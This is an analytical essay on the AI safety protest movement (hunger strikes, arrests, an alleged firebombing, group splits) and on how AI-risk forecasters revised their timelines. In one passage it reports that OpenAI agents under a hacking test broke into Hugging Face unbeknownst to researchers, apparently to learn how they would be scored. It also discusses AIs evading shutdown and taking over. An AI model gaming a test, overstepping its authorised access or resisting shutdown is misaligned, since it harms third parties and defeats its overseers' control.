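No published study appears to have given fusion or sacred-value scales to people in the AI safety movement. The surveys that found moral opposition to AI sampled the American public, not campaigners. The evidence on the movement consists of journalism, public statements and a few dramatic acts. It bears on most of the devoted-actor markers, but it is weaker than survey evidence because reporters write more often about hunger strikers than about people doing research.

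The answer also differs between parts of the movement. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the two best-known campaign groups. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, uses only legal means to seek a halt to the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore leads its separate American organisation. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI, then founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. Many other people in the movement never protest, and some of them work for Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals.

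### Who would accept a trade?

Stop AI comes closest to an absolute position. Morgan's (2026) profile of Reichstadter gives its aim as a permanent and binding international ban on AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and on anything more capable. Under a permanent ban, no benefit would be large enough to justify building such a system. But supporters may want the ban because of a factual belief that nobody will ever be able to control the system. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, quotes an opponent of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who complained that it has no proof its system "will stay safe forever". Someone who believes this might drop the demand if given proof, although it is hard to imagine what would count. An interviewer could test whether Stop AI's members would do so by asking them, as Baron and Leshner asked their participants, what would make a powerful AI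 system acceptable.

PauseAI asks for less, since a pause is supposed to end. Its members can treat human survival as sacred and still think it acceptable to build advanced AI under the right conditions. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026 sought only a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build more capable AI systems). *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a speaker who ended with "shut it down!" and then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement.

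Researchers in the movement also argue about the downsides of stopping. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writes that the sophisticated view among people she talks to is to worry about over-regulation. She disagrees, because she thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also expects that a halt would not last extremely long, since people would hardly forget about a technology with such large benefits. She still weighs the two harms against each other, though she finds them very unequal, whereas observers in Tetlock's hospital experiment took offence when a manager even hesitated between a child's life and a budget.

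Anthropic has made the most explicit trade. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small. Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) reports that the company has added six weeks of preparation before it trains each new model, and will decide in January whether to extend the policy. Anthropic argues that six weeks matters because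 leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

If the company held safety sacred, it would not limit the delay to six weeks. However, Amodei could reply that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place if it stopped. That would make the trade-off tragic, unless the real reason for continuing is revenue. A company's policy is also poor evidence about its staff, who may disagree with it and may hold things sacred that the company does not.

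In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. Although he co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that he does not have a confident answer. He is confident only that anyone who takes on this task must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He sets a demanding standard, but he is willing to consider the trade.

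Others have been harsher. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the non-profit had signed a joint statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the kind of AI the company warns about. The anger resembles the outrage Tetlock found at people who break a taboo. But people also get angry when a company doesn't live up to its advertising, so the statement is weak evidence that the signatories hold a sacred value.

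### Fasts, arrests and a resignation

The clearest evidence of sacrifice comes from Reichstadter. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He ended it after 30 days of taking only vitamins and electrolytes. The company did not respond. He has also faced charges over blockades of OpenAI's offices. Outside a San Francisco court, he said he was willing to go to jail and to do "whatever it nonviolently takes", because his children's future was at stake (Levy, 2025).

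Reichstadter had made similar sacrifices before. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to defend abortion rights. He may hold several values sacred, or he may be ready to use civil resistance for whichever cause seems most urgent. Either way, his fast over AI is weaker evidence about the AI safety movement than if he had protested only about AI.

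Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, followed Reichstadter's example with a hunger strike outside the London headquarters of Google DeepMind. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that he stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode, while another protester, Denys Sheremet, planned to continue. Trazzi kept campaigning, and in March 2026 he helped organise a march on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which Futurism put at nearly 200 people. He had replaced a tactic that endangered his health with a safer one, as a person who weighs consequences would.

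Elliot Callender, aged 22, started a hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, dates his daily updates from 23 November. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would lead him to stop. Four concern companies or governments:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
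- Anthropic halts all AI research and development and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty with one other country.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research and development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.

The other four conditions don't require anyone to give in. He would stop if he found a better use of his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health declined past limits he had set.

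According to Atran, devoted actors disregard easy ways out. Callender wrote some into his plan for the hunger strike, including the possibility that his time would be better spent elsewhere. He also considered the effect on the company. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying that it would be bad press for the company if he had to go 40 days or more. None of this shows that he would trade away human survival. He would end the fast in return for a warning label, but he would still oppose AI, and he planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that he was on his tenth day on 2 December.

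Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that month that he had left before his equity vested. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion, so leaving may have cost him a great deal of money, depending on how much equity he held. He joined a protest outside the company that day. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*, he says it "literally doesn't matter" whether people invest, because recursive self-improvement has to stop.

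Coxon's case is the closest parallel in the movement to the auction experiment, because he turned down real money. However, nobody offered him money to renounce his views. He declined to keep doing work he thought dangerous, which people with ordinary moral convictions also do. Someone who expects to die within a few years also has little use for shares that vest over that time.

Most members have given up less. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Atran's research would suggest a surge like this, since threat seems to turn commitment into willingness to act. But the same surge would occur if people with no special devotion had learned that the danger was greater than they thought. Signing up also takes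 little effort, and the figures don't show how many of the 681 were still volunteering a month later.

### Loyalty to the cause and to the group

The movement's organisations have split repeatedly over how to pursue the same aim. Elmore told Goldman that Kirchner and Reichstadter had wanted to break the law, so she "kicked them out". Stop AI, which Reichstadter had helped to found, says it later removed both men, in 2025, while Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. On either account, Reichstadter was already at odds with the group when he began his fast, or left it soon afterwards.

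These splits suggest that some members put the cause above the group, as most of the fighters in Iraq did when the researchers made them choose. But movements with no sacred values also split over tactics. Coxon's resignation is better evidence because he left a company that professed a commitment to safety, though leaving an employer is easier than leaving one's comrades in a war.

Without the fusion scales, nobody can say how many members feel at one with the cause. Reporters' accounts are ambiguous. Reichstadter talks about the danger to his own children, which could express fusion with humanity or a father's ordinary fear. Relations between campaigners and the companies they oppose can be friendly. Tadepalli complains that protesters in November brought signs with inside jokes for Anthropic's staff and appealed to the company's conscience. He quotes another report on the protest, "we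 actually like these people". Someone can be fused with a cause and still like its opponents, but such friendliness is very different from the hostility between groups that most fusion research has studied.

The hunger strikers also showed some resistance to peers. Members of the movement's online forums argued in 2025 that the strikes would achieve little, and that people who decide to risk their lives for a cause have usually miscalculated. The strikers went ahead. However, these critics shared the strikers' aim and disputed only the tactic, so the strikes do not show whether Reichstadter would still want to stop AI if the people he trusted no longer did.

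We also don't yet know whether members care about the aim regardless of how distant it is. People who expect a catastrophe by 2030 have an ordinary reason to act now. Finding people who expect it in 2080 and campaign just as hard would be more informative.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Despite its title, The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports charges against him, including attempted murder and arson, but no conviction.

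Earlier in the year Moreno-Gama had published an essay, "A Eulogy for Man", warning that AI could wipe out humanity. He praised the Martyr, who dies for ideas, and the Warrior, who is also willing to kill for them, and asked readers to follow the spirit of both. If he carried out the attack, his case comes closer to Atran's description of a devoted actor than anything else in the public record on AI, because it combines a threat to everyone, an idea worth dying for and a readiness to use violence.

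In Atran's theory, though, devotion grows among comrades who share a value, and Moreno-Gama seems to have had hardly any contact with other campaigners. PauseAI says that he joined its public chat forum on Discord about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he also joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after receiving a firm yes. PauseAI warned that people without peaceful outlets for their concerns may act alone, with nobody to support or restrain them.

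Both groups condemned the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the movement, told Goldman that its leaders still bear some responsibility, because talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. The suspect's essay partly supports her view, since it moves from discussing extinction to praising killing. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

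The two views are compatible, because a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still lead a few of the people who hear it to violence. To judge how dangerous the warnings are, one would need to know how many people heard them and how many of those would have turned to violence anyway. Hostility to technology executives extends beyond people who worry about extinction. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who know AI well were quick to condemn the attack, while many social media users outside AI circles cheered it.

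### Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Kirchner's case is more troubling for the movement, because he helped lead one of its groups. In February 2025, as Stop AI members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, he announced through a bullhorn that they would "put our bodies on the line". KQED reported that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. That autumn Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because he thought people shut down when they were frightened. The softer message apparently frustrated Kirchner, and Morgan reports that he stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

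According to Goldman, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Callers then told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company told its employees to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

If these reports are accurate, Kirchner kept to an uncompromising version of the cause when his group moved away from it. But the reports don't cover what else was happening in his life, and a dispute over leadership may have mattered as much as AI. Stop AI chose a different course from its founder and now says its leadership is committed to nonviolence in actions and statements.

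### From a few cases to a movement of thousands

A few hunger strikes can show that the movement has devoted actors, but not how many. Reporters have named five people who fasted or planned to: Reichstadter, Trazzi, Sheremet, Callender and Sky Parker, who joined Callender for a planned four days. Suppose the movement has 5,000 active members. If one devoted actor in ten would go on a public hunger strike, five strikers imply about 50 devoted actors, or 1% of the movement. If only one in 200 would, they imply 1,000, or 20%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so the movement could have very few devoted actors or a great many.

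Fewer people are also involved than the count of incidents suggests. The same person, Reichstadter, held the longest fast, was arrested several times and helped found Stop AI. A reader who comes across these stories separately may think they concern different people.

Cases are more useful for ruling out claims. It is no longer plausible that concern about AI never leads to serious sacrifice. It is also hard to argue that the movement as a whole is violent, since reporters have linked only two people in the movement or on its edges to serious threats or attacks, and one of them had barely taken part. Violence might be rare because few members would consider it, or because other members usually restrain those who would. Its rarity offers limited reassurance, because a single attacker can kill someone.

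### Why is there so little drastic action?

Pho describes a gap between the urgency that AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. Protest turnout supports this, because it has been small for a danger that some advocates believe could kill everyone within a few years. Transformer put the March 2026 protest in San Francisco at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that a London march in early 2026, the largest AI protest in Britain at the time, drew 300 people at its peak, some of whom had come about jobs or art. More than 100 gathered outside Anthropic in November, and police arrested about four after Stop AI blocked the entrance.

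Weak devotion could explain the gap: as with other alarming beliefs, many people who say that AI might destroy humanity may not let the belief disturb their plans. But a lack of drastic action is poor evidence of weak devotion. Someone who has spent ten years on safety research has given up more working time than someone who fasts for a month, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% has less reason to risk jail than someone who puts it at 90%.

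There is good evidence that the movement acts strategically. *Feel powerless about AI risk*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit, first advises readers to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns. It argues that persuasion could achieve a great deal because politicians fear public opinion, which is changing quickly on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some in the movement are trying to reach the general public, and that the founder of the non-profit Palisade Research had decided that the field needed communicators more than further research on his topic. Elmore says that PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views.

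PauseAI forbids even peaceful law-breaking, such as sitting in front of a door. A moral rule against violence would not require that, so strategy or respect for the law must explain at least part of the restraint. Elmore describes the group's work as "democratic change through democratic means", which suggests she values the process for itself as well as for its results. Pull The Plug, a British group with about 300 members, and Stop AI are willing to disrupt events or block buildings, but both reject violence or have used only peaceful disruption.

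There is also some evidence of a moral rule against violence. After the firebombing, PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for" and that Altman deserved to be safe too. Any group would have said something like this, whatever its members thought, so the statement is very weak evidence. The moderators' warnings are stronger evidence because they came months before the attack, when condemning violence would have won PauseAI and Stop AI no publicity. Reichstadter's promise to do whatever it "nonviolently" takes also sounds like two absolute commitments, one to protect his children at almost any sacrifice and one never to use violence.

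But people who accept a rule against private violence can still support some uses of force. The 80,000 Hours article lists sabotage by the American government, as a last resort, among the ways to stop China from racing ahead. Its author evidently thinks it matters who uses force and with what authority, and most people think the same about policing and war.

Why members avoid violence matters for Atran's hypothesis. If they avoid it because they think it would fail, they are weighing their chances of success, which counts against calling them devoted actors. If they avoid it because they think it is wrong, they may be as devoted as anyone Atran has studied but hold a second value that limits what they will do for the cause. Researchers could ask members whether they would support a violent act if it would succeed and would not damage the movement's reputation. Members who object only on strategic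 grounds should find the question difficult, while those who follow a moral rule should still say no.

On present evidence, strategy seems to best explain why the movement avoids blockades and hunger strikes. A moral rule seems to best explain why it rejects violence, and there are also strategic reasons to do so. Nobody has asked enough members to know how many are less committed than they sound.

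| Marker | Evidence for | Evidence against | Is it common in the movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to trade | Stop AI's permanent ban; Coxon's resignation | PauseAI's call for a pause; Anthropic's dropped pledge; open debate about over-regulation | Probably not for policies (moderate confidence); unknown for human survival itself |
| Actual sacrifice | Hunger strikes, arrests, equity given up | Small protests; most visible sacrifices come from a few people | Severe sacrifice is rare (high confidence); less visible sacrifice, such as a change of career, is uncounted |
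| Disregard of exits | Reichstadter's 30 days without a response | Callender's own conditions for stopping; Trazzi's decision to stop on medical advice | Probably not, even among hunger strikers (low confidence, few cases) |
| Resistance to peers | Hunger strikers ignored critics in the movement | The critics disputed the tactic, not the aim | Unknown |
| Indifference to distance in time | None | None, because the most visible campaigners expect the danger soon | Unknown |
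| Fusion | Talk of dying for ideas in one suspect's essay | Friendly relations with staff at the companies | Unknown, because nobody has used the scales |
| Value above group | Splits in PauseAI and Stop AI; Coxon's departure | Movements without sacred values also split | Possibly (low confidence) |
| Readiness for violence | The firebombing, if the charges are true; Kirchner's alleged threats | Bans and warnings that predate the attack; condemnation by both groups | No (moderate to high confidence) |

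## Have people worried about AI risk changed their forecasts when evidence came in?

Published forecasts are a better test of whether someone's beliefs respond to evidence than a hunger strike, which only shows how much they care about a cause. Once a date or probability is in print, it can be checked against what the person says later. Most of these forecasts are about when AI will match or surpass people at most work, and fewer are about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The two kinds need separate treatment because someone can move the date by several years and still think AI is just as dangerous as before.

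### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks working out why. Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on taboo trade-offs, helped run the study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

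Eleven participants were sceptics, who had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were worried about AI. Most were safety researchers or other specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study. Participants argued on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, whose views they had to summarise. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

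Each participant estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Changes | Five up, four down, one corrected typo | Six down, none up |

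Six of the worried participants, more than half, lowered their estimates, whereas people who treat an estimate as sacred should defend it or raise it under challenge. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, credited the response of governments and the public to AI in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, not the sceptics' arguments. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

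Small changes are normal in this kind of study. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of academics who had taken part in similar projects said they had changed their beliefs, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. The worried participants do not look unusually rigid by that standard. However, the academics described their beliefs in words, which can miss a small change that would show up in a percentage. The researchers chose people they expected to be collaborative, so the study is weak evidence about the most committed members of the movement.

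Neither misunderstanding nor differing expectations about the next few years explains much of the remaining gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and both thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the worried). They disagreed about what would follow, with the median worried participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or well-being (40% among the worried, 30% among sceptics).

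Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap between sceptics and worried participants to wider differences in outlook. Sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Worried participants began with the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Arguments about AI alone are unlikely to change either starting point, and neither is necessarily a sacred value.

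### A panel asked the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since set up a larger panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel includes people of every opinion about AI, so it shows how much informed people in general revise their forecasts. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 specialists and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 again, about nine months after their first ratings. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10.

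The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, but one point is a wide margin on this scale. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the specialists', which counts against the idea that superforecasters are too attached to the view that the world changes slowly to notice evidence of fast change.

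In the same survey, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among specialists and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. FRI used a demanding definition of AGI, an affordable system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. Specialists predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, one model had reached 3.1 hours.

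### The AI Futures Project's dates

The most detailed public record of changing forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Most of its authors already expected a later date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and other members had later ones.

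The table tracks the medians of the two main forecasters, but the milestones differ. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would value above its entire human software staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, since it would make even the best human researchers unnecessary.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new forecasting model |
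| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the tasks AI can complete |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two further forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The shift in 2025 towards later forecast dates is the best evidence in this record against the idea that committed people only ever become more alarmed. A later date makes a campaign seem less urgent, and it was also embarrassing for the people who had published the scenario *AI 2027*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which tracks named forecasters, found that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their forecasts to later dates that year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lowered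 his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible. He also acknowledged that the steady trend might justify more confidence in automation by 2033.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained why they now expected advanced AI sooner. Much of the change came from data published by METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months and now thought it doubled every four, or grew about eightfold a year instead of four-and-a-half-fold. He also cut the length of task an Automated Coder would have to manage from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, this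 second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It rests on his judgement of how long a task is long enough, so it leaves more room for bias than a measured trend does. Lifland moved his forecast from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

The August revision was small for Lifland and larger for Kokotajlo. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and found that all the methods gave similar dates. They also decided that their forecasts would from then on assume development as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown. Their earlier documentation had implied an allowance for slowdowns, although some of them had already been assuming none,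 so the dates before and after August may not be strictly comparable. They admitted that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing the numbers that went into the model.

The largest revision came less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this a probability below 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's forecast is therefore at least two years earlier than it was in August, even though it is now for a harder milestone.

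Forecasters should revise their forecasts substantially after an event that was so unlikely under their model. But the evidence behind this change is hard for outsiders to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that METR's own staff had not expected so much acceleration. He thinks many of those who revised their forecasts were making up for not updating months earlier, when the companies were already saying much the same. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

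Some evidence points the other way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that usage records from staff at OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than METR's benchmark suggests. He adds that at OpenAI, the length of task AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. His comparison omits the fastest company, Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. If forecasters who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report ignored Naam's data without saying why, they would be discounting evidence in the same one-sided way as Ben in the earlier example.

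### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and by July they had revised this to about 75%. They also reported that another way of averaging the predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. They preferred the 65% figure because they thought its method was better, although it made their scenario look less accurate.

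The blog Second Thoughts fairly objected that the 65% grade mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and noted that by the project's own estimate AI was speeding up programmers only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. An AI Futures author replied that AI companies' revenue, which the blog had put at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded the prediction.

Their handling of one failed prediction is more mixed. They had expected the public to pay more attention to AI, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. Discussing the August post, one author suggested that they should perhaps have left this prediction out when estimating the speed of progress, since public attention does not make AI more or less capable. The argument is reasonable, but he made it after the result was known, and leaving the prediction out would have moved their dates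 earlier. He did concede that readers should trust the survey over his impression that people were talking about AI more.

### Do forecasters move independently?

In the excerpted history from *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, Benjamin Todd was the only person tracked who moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. They may all have responded correctly to the same evidence. But many of them also read one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

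Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI Futures do not simply copy each other's forecasts, which remained about two years apart before November. When a reader asked which milestones might settle the difference, Lifland agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning" but did not name any.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has published a running community estimate for AGI throughout this period. That estimate is of limited use for studying whether people change their minds, because the median forecast can shift as people join or stop forecasting, even if no individual revises a prediction.

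### Has anyone changed their mind about the danger?

All the AI Futures Project's revisions concern dates. Earlier dates can raise someone's estimate of the danger without changing their view of AI itself, because they leave less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median specialist put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who shared both estimates and raised the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 80% should raise their overall estimate from 4.4% to 8.4%, even though they still think fast AI is as dangerous as before.

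Recorded changes in people's estimates of the danger itself are much rarer. Three of the six reductions in the 2023 study only partly count, because they reflected confidence in governments and not in AI. In 2026, after METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz lists this among the updates the report prompted, but Christiano's warning combines a view about speed with a view about danger, so it is unclear from the warning how much either changed.

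Most well-known estimates of AI risk are single statements, not revisions. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), which cites both estimates, points out that the usual way to hold forecasters to account is to set a deadline and wait, which does not work for a prediction that everyone will die. In a December 2024 survey cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme loss of human power at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

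Forecasting smaller disasters may partly get around Harford's problem. FRI now has AI models forecast events such as the loss of a thousand lives, which would become visible long before an extinction. But a good record of predicting small disasters would not prove that someone can predict an unprecedented one.

### What sceptics said would change their minds

The participants in the 2023 study looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. They and the researchers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that such demonstrations would shift their estimates, whereas theoretical arguments generally did not. Worried participants said that they would be less worried if years of progress passed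 without this happening. Both sides therefore named evidence that would count against their own views, which people rarely do for a belief they regard as beyond question.

Even the best crux would be expected to narrow the typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much an informative question might move someone with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If the sign appeared, the sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4%, and if not, it would fall to 0.4%. So someone could more than triple their estimate after a serious incident and still sound like a sceptic.

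People in both groups also said they would learn a lot if their peers changed their minds. Holders of sacred values are expected to resist social influence, so this is a further sign that most participants treated their estimates as ordinary beliefs.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. This came closer than any earlier event to the demonstrations sceptics had asked for. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. Someone worried about AI could point out that the agents attacked a real company on their own initiative and coordinated with each other. A sceptic could reply that they were pursuing a test score in a badly secured environment, and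 that this does not show they could copy themselves or resist being shut down.

The public argument changed quickly. A Bloomberg article, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, described people who predict catastrophe as returning to the centre of the debate after two years of seeming to lose it. But a reader of the AI Futures blog wrote that most of the general public either did not hear about the intrusion or dismissed it as hype.

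Neither account shows how individual sceptics responded to the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel answered its questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June, before the intrusion. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, published in September 2026, still gave the specialists' estimates from that survey, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up that asks the eleven sceptics from 2023 their original question again.

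Some sceptics decline to give a probability. In 2026 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, republished their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote that today's estimates are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024, and compared an unexplained probability to a claim that aliens will land within ten years. An intrusion does not refute their objection, which is to the method of forecasting. But sceptics who reject probabilities need another way to show that they respond to evidence, such as naming the kind of incident that would lead them to support stricter rules.

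### People who publish no forecast

The same difficulty applies to the most committed people in the AI safety movement. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish forecasts for a living, and their reputations depend partly on admitting mistakes. The hunger strikers are known for their demands, not for a series of dated probabilities. If certainty makes people less interested in forecasting, the public record of forecasts will mostly cover people who are willing to revise, and the movement will look more open to evidence than it is.

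People can also change their estimates without changing their advice. In November the AI Futures authors called for an urgent pause or slowdown because they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher so soon. If their dates moved back to the 2030s and they still wanted an immediate halt, they might have other good reasons, such as the time needed to negotiate a treaty. Having published a forecast, they would at least have to give those reasons. Someone who has always demanded a halt without giving a date or a probability never has to explain why their advice stayed the same.

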